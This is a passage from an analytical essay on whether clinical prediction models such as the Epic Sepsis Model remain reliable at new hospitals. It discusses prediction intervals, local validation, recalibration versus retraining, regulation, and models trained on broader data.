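The forecast is useless with three hospitals and impossible with only one, because a single result doesn't show how much hospitals differ. This is a more exact reason for Van Calster and colleagues' complaint about single validations than the word "snapshot" is. Someone who saw only the confidence interval from 100 hospitals might expect an AUROC of about 0.65 at the next hospital, and could easily be wrong by 0.10.

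Testing a model at many sites can sometimes support a firm forecast about a new one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 in hospital, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The forecast for the number of deaths was much vaguer, as a new hospital could expect anything from 23% to 189% of the number the model predicted. But the prediction interval for the calibration slope was 0.34 to 0.66, well below the ideal value of 1. A hospital could therefore be fairly confident, before testing the model on its own patients, that it would exaggerate the difference in risk between high-risk and low-risk patients.

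### How far can a hospital trust the forecast?

A prediction interval assumes that the new hospital and those already tested are like random draws from the same population. The nine hospitals belonged to one American network, and one team tested them all in the same way. The interval of 0.49 to 0.82 is therefore a reasonable forecast for a tenth hospital in that network. It is much less reliable for an independent rural hospital, and there is little reason to apply it to a hospital in Rotterdam.

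In a later study, Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in four other American health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The highest result lies just outside the interval. Their study selected patients and scores slightly differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that hospitals in general differ in ways not seen within one network.

The calculation also assumes that the hospitals' true values follow a bell curve. Nine results are too few to check this properly, and the two lowest are further from the mean than the highest ones are. Statisticians often convert AUROCs to another scale before calculating, partly because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Using the logit scale here gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.80.

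A hospital may be able to narrow the forecast by taking its own characteristics into account. In the network, the model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, so a hospital with a high sepsis rate should expect a result in the lower part of the range. But hospitals differ in many characteristics, and nine hospitals are too few to estimate the effect of even one with much confidence.

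### Combining outside results with a small local test

The same mathematics shows that outside evidence matters most when the local test is small. Suppose a small hospital, similar to the nine, tests version 1 on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis, and finds an AUROC of 0.75. The standard error is about 0.045, so the test alone is compatible with a true value from 0.66 to 0.84. The results from the nine hospitals make the top of that range less plausible.

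To combine the two sources, the hospital can weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The variance of the local result is 0.045², or about 0.0020. The variance of the forecast from the other hospitals is about 0.073², or 0.0053, so the local result receives about 72% of the weight. The combined estimate is approximately

0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.65 = 0.72

with a range of about 0.65 to 0.80. If the hospital had tested 10,000 patients with 400 cases of sepsis, its own result would have received about 96% of the weight, and the other hospitals would hardly have mattered.

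Youssef and colleagues are therefore right about a large hospital with plenty of recent cases, which has little need of other hospitals' results once it has tested the model itself. A small hospital needs both its own test results and those from other hospitals. Any hospital needs outside results to decide which models are worth testing.

### How many hospitals test models themselves?

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals that use predictive models in their electronic records. In 2024, 82% of these hospitals said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data. The share that reported testing all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested the models, and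 about 3% reported testing none.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models were not part of the record system. In this larger group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy. About a third did not do any of three local checks (accuracy, bias and performance after introduction) on most of their models.

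The hospitals that test least are mostly those with fewer resources. Chang and colleagues found that 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. The figure was 59% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and 74% for others. It was 53% for hospitals owned by state or local government and 83% for those run for profit. The supplier of the record system seems to matter too, since 80% of the market leader's customers had tested all or most of their models, compared with 52% of other suppliers' customers.

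Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of them used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Combined with the testing figures, these rates suggest that roughly a fifth of all hospitals in each group used predictive models without having tested most of them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the difference in use persisted in 2025, with hospitals in systems 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar independent hospitals.

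Independent and remote hospitals do the least testing of their own, so they have to rely most on results from elsewhere. Those results often come from large academic hospitals, such as the one that supplied the MIMIC data, which are the kind least like them. A prediction interval based on academic hospitals would probably be too narrow for independent and remote ones, or centred on the wrong value.

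The survey may also overstate how much testing is local. About half of the hospitals responded, and the answers do not show how many patients a test included or whether the model did well. The question on accuracy gave sensitivity and specificity as examples, so a hospital could answer yes without having checked calibration. It also asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test at another hospital in its network. In the network that tested version 1 of the sepsis model, a hospital with an AUROC of 0.54 could have answered yes based on a test at another hospital with an AUROC of 0.72.

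## Can recalibration on local data make a system reliable again?

If a model performs poorly when a hospital tests it on its own patients, the hospital can adjust the model instead of rejecting it. Adjustments range from moving the alert threshold to training a new version on local records. Larger adjustments can correct more kinds of error, but they need more local data.

| Adjustment | What changes | What it can repair |
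|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | The score at which staff receive an alert | Too many or too few alerts |
| New intercept | All predicted risks move up or down together | Risks that are too high or too low on average |
| New intercept and slope | The risks also spread out or draw together | Risks that are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Refitting | The weight the model gives each input | Poor ranking, if the inputs matter differently here |
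| Retraining | Potentially everything, including the choice of inputs | Poor ranking, including any that better local inputs could improve |

### How recalibration works

Recalibration in the strict sense means changing the intercept, or the intercept and slope together. It works on the log-odds, or logit, of a predicted risk p:

logit p = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The adjusted risk, p′, comes from

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

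where a is the intercept and b the slope. Leaving a model alone amounts to setting a to 0 and b to 1.

Suppose a model's predictions are based on a disease prevalence of 10%, but the prevalence at a new hospital is 5% and nothing else differs. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20 and those of 5% are −2.94, so the hospital should subtract about 0.75 from every patient's log-odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The adjustment lowers them to about −1.6, which is a risk of 17%.

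A hospital rarely knows that prevalence is the only difference, so statisticians choose the value of a that makes the predicted risks add up to the number of cases the hospital has had. For model B in the earlier ward example, setting a to −1.46 lowers the expected number of sepsis cases from 43 to the actual 20. This one change corrects most of the error, as the four predicted risks become 5%, 13%, 35% and 68%, close to the actual rates of 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%.

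A slope below 1 moves the predicted risks towards 50%, which suits a model whose predictions are too extreme. With an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 0.5, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%.

Some models need both a new intercept and a new slope. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy gave odds that were about six times too low. A new intercept corrected the average but left the slope wrong. Changing both brought the measured intercept and slope to exactly 0 and 1, their ideal values. This method always produces those values on the data used for the adjustment, so the adjusted model can only be properly tested on new patients.

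### Why recalibration cannot improve ranking

The AUROC depends only on which patient in each pair has the higher predicted risk. If p₁ > p₂ and b > 0, then

a + b × logit p₁ > a + b × logit p₂, and therefore p₁′ > p₂′.

Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order of risk, including ties, cannot change the AUROC. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients hardly better than chance at two hospitals. Recalibrating it there would have given nearly everyone the same risk, which would have been accurate on average but almost useless.

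Recalibration may not change which patients trigger an alert. After the adjustment in the first example, a hospital that lowers its alert threshold from 30% to 17% still flags the same patients. Recalibration matters when people act on the risk itself, such as when a doctor tells a patient the figure or a guideline recommends treatment above 10%.

Improving how a model ranks patients requires refitting or retraining it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, gives the usual advice that when a model ranks patients well but its risk estimates are wrong, simple recalibration often corrects them about as well as a more complex revision does. The larger revision may be necessary if the ranking is poor. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer research using blood samples, says the choice should also depend on how much data is available.

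### How much local data does each adjustment need?

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs enough cases to estimate the model's sensitivity. With 100 cases, it can estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points.

The precision of a new intercept also depends mainly on the number of cases. With n patients, its standard error is roughly 1 ÷ √[n × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)], or somewhat more if the patients' risks vary widely. The table applies this formula to the hospital with a prevalence of 5%, where the right correction is −0.75, which lowers a 30% risk to 17%.

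| Local patients | Expected cases | 95% range for the estimated correction | What a 30% risk might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | −1.65 to +0.15 | 8% to 33% |
| 500 | 25 | −1.15 to −0.35 | 12% to 23% |
| 2,000 | 100 | −0.95 to −0.55 | 14% to 20% |

With only 100 patients, an unlucky hospital could raise risks that it should have cut by almost half.

A slope is harder to estimate, and refitting means estimating a weight for every input. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared these adjustments. They built a score from a 2015 survey of American high-school students to identify those who had attempted suicide in the past year, and applied it to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the risk in three of the four.

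They then adjusted the score on samples of 250 to 4,000 students and tested it on students from other sampling areas, repeating this 50 times for each survey. They counted a score as closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its slope within 0.1 of 1. The table shows how often each method met this standard with samples of 1,000 students, about 100 of whom had attempted suicide.

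| Survey | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The simplest adjustment did best every time. With 2,000 students, it met the standard in at least 92% of the runs. With 250 students, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, which worsened a ranking that had not needed correcting. In 2021 the original score already met the standard, and adjusting it mainly added noise. A hospital might need somewhat fewer records, because the survey's complex design meant that 1,000 students provided only as much information as about 380 to 640 from a simple random sample.

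Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, found the same danger by simulating patients with known true risks. Recalibrating models built on 500 patients with data from another 100 in the same population made them worse. In one scenario, the average gap between predicted and true risk rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even recalibrating on 500 patients did slight harm when the model was built on 3,000 patients and was already fairly accurate. Isotonic regression, which replaces the formula with any curve that never falls, was the worst method with both 100 and 500 patients.

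Recalibration was much more useful when the model started out badly wrong. Ebrahim also used data from a stroke trial in which 80% of patients in one population died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% in another. Models built on the first population were wrong by 20 to 22 percentage points on average in the second. Adjusting the intercept and slope using data from 500 local patients reduced this to about 2 points. In sepsis data, where the death rate was 4.9% in one population and 19% in the other, the error fell from 12–14 points to about 3. A hospital with few cases should therefore recalibrate only if the model's error is larger than the uncertainty of the correction.

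### Results from models in new places

A simple adjustment works best when a model still ranks patients well. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts whether people with COPD will die within five years of diagnosis. They rebuilt it from the records of 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012, and tested it on patients diagnosed from then until the end of 2014. For two regional tests, they excluded each region's earlier patients when building the model.

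| Later patients | Number | AUROC | Predicted survival | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 0.79 | 76% | 79% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.80 | 75% | 81% |
| North East | 235 | 0.79 | 75% | 75% |

The AUROC hardly varied, but the model's predictions were too pessimistic overall and in London. A new intercept removed nearly all of the average error. However, Elayan and colleagues mostly tested the adjusted models on the same patients used to adjust them, and applied a statistical correction for the resulting optimism.

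One of their tests did use later patients. They adjusted the model to people diagnosed between 2010 and September 2012, then applied it to those diagnosed afterwards. The gap between predicted and actual survival was just under 1 percentage point, compared with 3 points for the original model. Survival may have gone on improving, and an adjustment based on past patients cannot allow for that.

Elayan and colleagues also built a new model using only the 235 patients in the North East. Its AUROC was 0.73 and its calibration slope was 0.29, so its predicted risks were far too extreme. The original model, which used no data from the region, performed much better.

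One intensive care model ranked patients by risk less accurately at a second hospital. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested Pacmed Critical, which estimates the risk that a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within seven days. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.78 at the Amsterdam hospital that supplied the original data and 0.72 at a similar hospital in Leiden. After retraining on Leiden's earlier records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 for Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019. The Leiden version also had extra inputs on severity of illness and medical specialty, which may explain part of the gain.

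De Hond and colleagues also compared the retrained model with the Amsterdam model recalibrated for Leiden. They calculated each model's net benefit, which counts the patients correctly identified as high risk and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a risk threshold of 5%, the net benefit was about 30 per 1,000 patients for the recalibrated model and 35 for the retrained one. At a threshold of 20%, it was about 2 for the recalibrated model and 5 for the retrained one. A hospital with fewer admissions to train on than Leiden's 10,052 could therefore have got most of the benefit of retraining from recalibration if its staff acted on risks of 5% or more, but less than half if they acted only on risks of 20% or more.

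The largest study of local retraining in this report, *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* (van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues, 2024), covers 253,010 operations at three hospitals. It tests PERISCOPE, which predicts infections after surgery. The researchers first trained PERISCOPE on operations in Leiden from 2014 to 2021 and tested it on operations from 2022 and 2023 in Leiden, Nijmegen and the Belgian city of Genk. They then retrained it on earlier operations in Nijmegen and Genk and repeated the tests. The table gives the results for infections within 30 days.

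| | Leiden | Nijmegen, before | Nijmegen, after | Genk, before | Genk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | 14% | 15% | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Intercept (ideal 0) | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −1.08 | −0.02 |
| Slope (ideal 1) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

Infections were about as common in Nijmegen as in Leiden, yet the Leiden model ranked patients less well in Nijmegen and overestimated their risks. In Genk it ranked patients better than in Leiden, but the risks it predicted were much too high on average and varied too little between patients.

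A new intercept and slope could have corrected most of the calibration error at both hospitals, but could not have raised the AUROC by 0.05 or 0.06. Van der Meijden and colleagues did not test recalibration on its own, so their results do not show how much of the improvement required retraining. They had unusually large datasets for retraining, with 58,575 earlier operations in Nijmegen and 69,410 in Genk. In a conference abstract, *AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction*, the same team calls the retrained versions "recalibrated", so a hospital that reads about a recalibrated model should check what its developers changed.

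Even after local training, a model can perform better in some places than in others. PERISCOPE did better in Genk than in the other two cities, and the performance of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model varied between health systems that had tuned it.

### Should a hospital find the cause first?

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model before asking why its predicted risks are wrong. In their main example, hospital A builds a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and adjusts it, but the miscalibration arose because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. If hospital A's approach is the usual one, the adjusted model will be worse than the original at most other hospitals. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's approach, the adjusted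 model will soon be wrong even at hospital B.

The same reasoning applies to faults. Suppose a hospital's laboratory machine gives readings that are too high, so that a model overestimates everyone's risk. Recalibration lowers the estimates, but they will be too low once the machine is repaired. Recalibration can also hide poor care. If a model predicts 20 deaths after heart surgery and 40 patients die, the difference is a reason to examine the surgery and aftercare. Recalibrating the model to predict 40 deaths removes that warning.

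Local practice can enter a model through the definition of the outcome. For PERISCOPE, Van der Meijden and colleagues counted a patient as infected if, among other things, staff gave antibiotics for more than 72 hours, not counting preventive courses. At a hospital that prescribes long courses too readily, retraining would teach the model to predict those prescriptions, and the model would score well on a test that used the same definition. Van der Meijden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may need adapting to each hospital.

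Knowing the cause can also save work elsewhere. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model built on a screening trial, in which staff recorded every patient's family history. In ordinary clinics, doctors may note a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk there than in the trial. Anyone moving a model between trials and clinics can use this knowledge without collecting new data. Someone who knows the cause may also see that recalibration is the wrong fix. Two dementia models built on younger people remained inaccurate in older people after researchers changed the intercept, because body weight and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages.

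Swaminathan and colleagues also point out that a "local" area has no agreed size. They expect patients in London to differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. In the COPD results, a correction based on all regions would have left London's predicted survival almost 3 percentage points too low and made the North East's about 3 points too high. But the North East had only 235 patients, and the uncertainty in its result is wide enough to include the national error. A smaller area makes a correction more specific but less certain. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and most of these could never collect enough cases.

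The main reply is that wrong risk estimates can harm patients while the investigation continues. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves imagine a heart attack model whose estimates are 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk hears that it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. The hospital could switch the model off, but it would also lose the model's ranking of patients by risk.

The causes may also be impossible to establish. The intensive care units in Amsterdam and Leiden had similar patients and care, and de Hond and colleagues could only suggest why the model did worse in Leiden. Many of the explanations that Swaminathan and colleagues collected are tentative. For the prostate cancer model, they list more thorough biopsies, changes in the grading of tumours and the recording of family history, without estimating how much each contributed. Ma and colleagues could not identify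 a single cause of the changes in their surveys, but a new intercept corrected most of the error.

Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the causes of the error, so the dispute is mostly about whether to investigate or recalibrate first. When an error is large enough to change patients' treatment, it seems better to recalibrate at once, keep the original model, and treat the correction as temporary until the hospital has checked its equipment, records and care. When the error is small, waiting does little harm, and a correction from a small sample could easily make the error worse. The objection is strongest against offering a recalibrated model to other hospitals as an improvement, since they may not share whatever made the adjustment necessary.

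### Is an adjusted model still the same system?

How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the adjustment. A new threshold leaves AUROC and calibration unchanged, but the old figures for sensitivity and false alarms no longer hold. A new intercept or slope preserves the evidence about ranking but not about calibration. Retraining produces a different model, which the old results do not describe.

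PERISCOPE's three versions use the same list of inputs and the same training procedure, but different inputs were important at each hospital. Only one input, whether the operation was a high-risk procedure, was consistently important. The good result in Genk is therefore weak evidence about the version in Nijmegen. Together, the three results are better evidence about the training procedure. They suggest that a fourth hospital with tens of thousands of past operations could use it to build a useful version of its own.

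Regulators also have to decide when a changed model needs a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This version of the guidance dates from August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025) and was still the final version in early 2026.

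FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version, gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The plan for this system allows the manufacturer to retrain it for speed, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and meets this condition needs no new application. The manufacturer does need a new application for using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not include that change.

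A plan can cover local changes as well as global ones, but it must specify which changes are local. A manufacturer could therefore obtain permission in advance to recalibrate a model at each hospital, provided that it uses a minimum number of cases and each version passes a test. Plans are optional, and because they are for manufacturers, they do not authorise a hospital to alter a product as it likes.

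Under the European Medical Device Regulation of 2017, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a purchased model without the supplier could therefore become responsible for the model as its manufacturer.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the American approach. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning while in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. But these provisions will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest.

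## Do models trained on broader data need less local testing?

Developers trained many of the models described so far on records from one or a few hospitals. If these models fail elsewhere because they learned patterns specific to those hospitals, training on data from hundreds of hospitals, or from much of the internet, might solve the problem and eventually make local testing unnecessary.

Broader training might raise a model's average performance at new hospitals. It might also narrow the differences in performance between hospitals and let people predict where the model will fail. A hospital could not skip its own test on the basis of a higher average alone.

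### Training on several hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 311,400 intensive care stays from four databases. Three of the databases each came from a single hospital, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Boston (MIMIC), and the fourth, eICU, came from more than 200 American hospitals. The researchers tested neural networks on each database after training them on one of the others or on the other three combined. The table shows one type of network's average AUROC across the four test databases.

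| Training data | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other database, on average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| The best single other database | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| The other three databases combined | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The database's own records | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Training on pooled databases raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 compared with training on a single outside database. Networks trained on the best single database predicted death about as well as the pooled networks and kidney injury better, but a hospital would not know beforehand which database that was. The pooled networks still had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.07 lower than networks trained on local records, and often overestimated patients' risks.

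Variety in the training data seems to help in itself, although some of the gain from broader data could come from having more of it. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* compared models trained on equal amounts of data, and those trained on several groups of patients did significantly better in new settings than those trained on one.

A model can also perform as well at a new site as at its original one, yet worse than a model trained locally. The sepsis network trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.74 on eICU and 0.76 in Boston, but a network trained in Boston reached 0.82 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there is enough data.

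### Models pretrained on very large record collections

Some newer models first learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a test, a prescription or a transfer. Developers then use them to make particular predictions. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models pretrained on 115 billion medical events from Epic's Cosmos database. Comet's scores improved predictably with larger models and more data, which supports the claim about average performance. A hospital considering such a model would learn more from tests at other institutions.

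Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, compared pretrained networks with LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. They tested both on 12 outcomes, such as death and the need for a ventilator, using data from 122,251 intensive care patients at two health systems in the Chicago area and one hospital in Boston. When they moved the models to another institution, the pretrained networks' average AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.785, while LightGBM's fell from 0.793 to 0.715.

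The pretrained networks may have benefited from local data, which the transferred LightGBM models did not use. Each network needs a small classifier for every outcome, and Burkhart and colleagues seem to have fitted these classifiers on the training records of the institution where they ran the test.

Tests of two other models on Stanford records show how much local work a transfer can involve. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that its model, EHR-FM, needed only a handful of Stanford examples to outperform a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. But more than 20% of the medical codes did not match at first, so the researchers had to align them. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) tested a model from NYU Langone in New York without any Stanford examples,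 and dropped the information its vocabulary did not cover. The model had some success, but training on enough Stanford data worked better.

*Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) used a language model to translate records in different languages into a common one. After the resulting predictive model was adapted using all of a new hospital's training data, it performed about as well as a model trained on that hospital's data alone.

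The best result for broad training comes from ICareFM, a model trained on 650,000 intensive care stays in the United States, Europe and China (*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*). According to a talk announcement from CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, a version later adapted to the German hospital Robert Bosch Krankenhaus outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. Few hospitals have that much data, so most might do better with an adapted broad model than with one of their own.

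### When a local model does as well

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured how useful outside data is to a hospital. They trained models on several intensive care databases and tested them on another. They then trained new models on increasingly large samples of patients from that database, until the new models performed as well as the first models.

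Matching the outside models took about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of the six main databases. For a Chinese children's hospital, about 100 patients were enough to match the outside models' predictions of two blood test results. At those five databases, outside data added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. The ICareFM result suggests that a larger pretrained model can remain useful beyond that point.

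A simple local model can also outperform a more complex one developed elsewhere. In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, LightGBM trained on local records had an average AUROC of 0.793, slightly above the 0.785 of pretrained networks transferred from other institutions. The gap was larger for the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether alerts are correct. LightGBM scored 0.345 on that measure and the transferred networks 0.315. Networks pretrained on local records scored about the same as LightGBM, at 0.341. Pretraining on all three institutions' data raised the networks' AUROC by only 0.006 over local pretraining.

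*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reached a similar conclusion using the Boston data and data from a European university hospital. Simple models such as logistic regression transferred more reliably than complex ones, and outside data helped only when local data was scarce.

### General language models

General language models are trained on far more varied text than any hospital holds, and they can read notes that have no fixed format. In *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, Bhatt, Warner and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024 that is well behind current ones, on 1,412 reports from three Yale hospitals. The reports differed in length and style between hospitals. Without further training, the model was 95.5% to 100% accurate, depending on the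 hospital, at identifying reports of a procedure to open a blocked heart artery.

The accuracy of Meditron-7B, a smaller model trained on medical texts, ranged from 21% to 60% across hospitals. That contrast exaggerates the benefit of a broad model, because Meditron-7B answered yes for 90% of the reports. Its accuracy at each hospital therefore largely reflected how many reports there described the procedure.

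Llama's overall accuracy was 84% on a harder task, deciding whether a procedure was complex, and 42% of the reports it classed as complex were not. Bhatt and colleagues found significant differences between the three hospitals on this task, although all belong to one health system. A model's consistency on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that it will be consistent on a harder one.

Further training on clinical notes does not necessarily carry over to other wards. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) trained the same Llama model to sort passages from notes into categories. Its F1 score was 0.94 on notes like those it was trained on and 0.60 on notes from neonatal intensive care. The neonatal test had only 227 passages, and some of its categories were new to the model.

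How much performance differs between sites also depends on the measure. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) reports high AUROCs across research sites, from 0.926 to 0.991. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%, so the error rate at the worst site was about twice that at the best. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) studied a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. When the model came from another site, its score for word overlap with the doctors' reports fell from 0.56 to 0.36, but its score for similarity of meaning fell only from 0.87 to 0.80. Much of the loss was probably due to differences in local reporting style. However, scores for meaning are often high even for unrelated texts, so the smaller fall could still include medical errors.

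### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its AI Consult tool checks their notes. In the trial that Michigan Public (2026) describes, the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another older model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Those results depended on fitting the tool to the clinics' routines and encouraging staff to use it.

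*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 of these clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. Experts judged 4% of 1,000 serious alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate.

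The tool's estimated effect was favourable at 14 of the 16 clinics, and Agweyu and colleagues describe the variation between clinics as low. But there were only 196 treatment failures, about 12 per clinic, so the variation is estimated imprecisely. The estimated standard deviation of the effect between clinics was 0.22 on the log-odds scale, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.67. If it were 0.01, the tool would have practically the same effect at every clinic, but if it were 0.67, the tool could cut the odds of treatment failure by four fifths at one clinic and nearly triple them at another.

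All 16 clinics also share an owner and a record system. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial team says its findings still need to be evaluated in richer countries, where care is already better.

### Do the differences between hospitals narrow?

A local test would be less useful if a model's performance varied less between hospitals. In the earlier example, the AUROC of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across hospitals, and a small hospital gave 72% of the weight to its own test of 40 sepsis cases. If the standard deviation were 0.02 and the average were known precisely, the hospital would give the same test only about 16% of the weight.

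The evidence that broader training reduces the need for local testing is mixed. When Burkhart and colleagues moved their pretrained networks between institutions, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.776 to 0.796, compared with 0.685 to 0.735 for LightGBM. But all three were large American institutions, experts had converted their records to a common format, and each figure is an average over 12 outcomes.

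Rockenschaub and colleagues found much larger differences. The pooled networks for kidney injury had an AUROC of 0.86 at the Dutch hospital and 0.68 at the Swiss one. Networks trained on a single outside database averaged 0.82 and 0.69 at the same two hospitals, so pooling did not narrow the gap between them. Its main benefit was protecting a hospital from a badly chosen source of training data. In *PANCDetect*, a model trained on insurance claims predicted pancreatic cancer six months ahead with an AUROC of 0.79 on one outside collection of hospital records and 0.71 on another.

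### Can anyone tell in advance where a model will fail?

The claim that broader training makes failures predictable has the least support. Londschien and colleagues found that a model's errors were not always largest at the hospitals whose data differed most from its training data, because some predictions are harder at some hospitals even for a local model. Measuring how unusual a hospital's data are would therefore not be enough to forecast the model's errors there.

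Special training methods have not solved the problem either. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five that are meant to help models work at new hospitals, and none was consistently better than ordinary pooling. One of them, VREx, penalises a network for performing unequally across its training hospitals. It raised the AUROC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.68 to 0.75 but lowered it on eICU from 0.80 to 0.66. Without data from the hospital in question, nobody could have known whether VREx would improve or worsen performance there.

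A model's performance at a new hospital is easier to predict when the hospital belongs to a population that the developers have already sampled widely. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that tests across many eICU hospitals gave a reasonable estimate of performance at other hospitals in the same database. Training data from more than 200 American hospitals probably include one that resembles the new hospital. A hospital considering a commercial language model usually cannot check for such a resemblance, because suppliers seldom disclose their training text.

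## Over which cases should reliability be measured?

Judging that a new hospital resembles the hospitals in a database requires deciding which resemblances matter. Doctors face the same decision over a single alert. Suppose a doctor in Michigan receives one from version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Most alerts are false, so the doctor can reasonably conclude only that the patient has some chance of sepsis. At thresholds that catch 60% of cases, about one alert in five was correct across the four health systems where researchers tested version 2, but in Michigan alone about one in eight was. The proportion may be different again among patients of the same age with the same illness this winter.

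The alert belongs to all three groups, so there is some reason to apply each group's figure to it. Under process reliabilism, whether the doctor's belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. We can't tell whether it is justified until somebody says which group of cases to count.

### One belief, many processes

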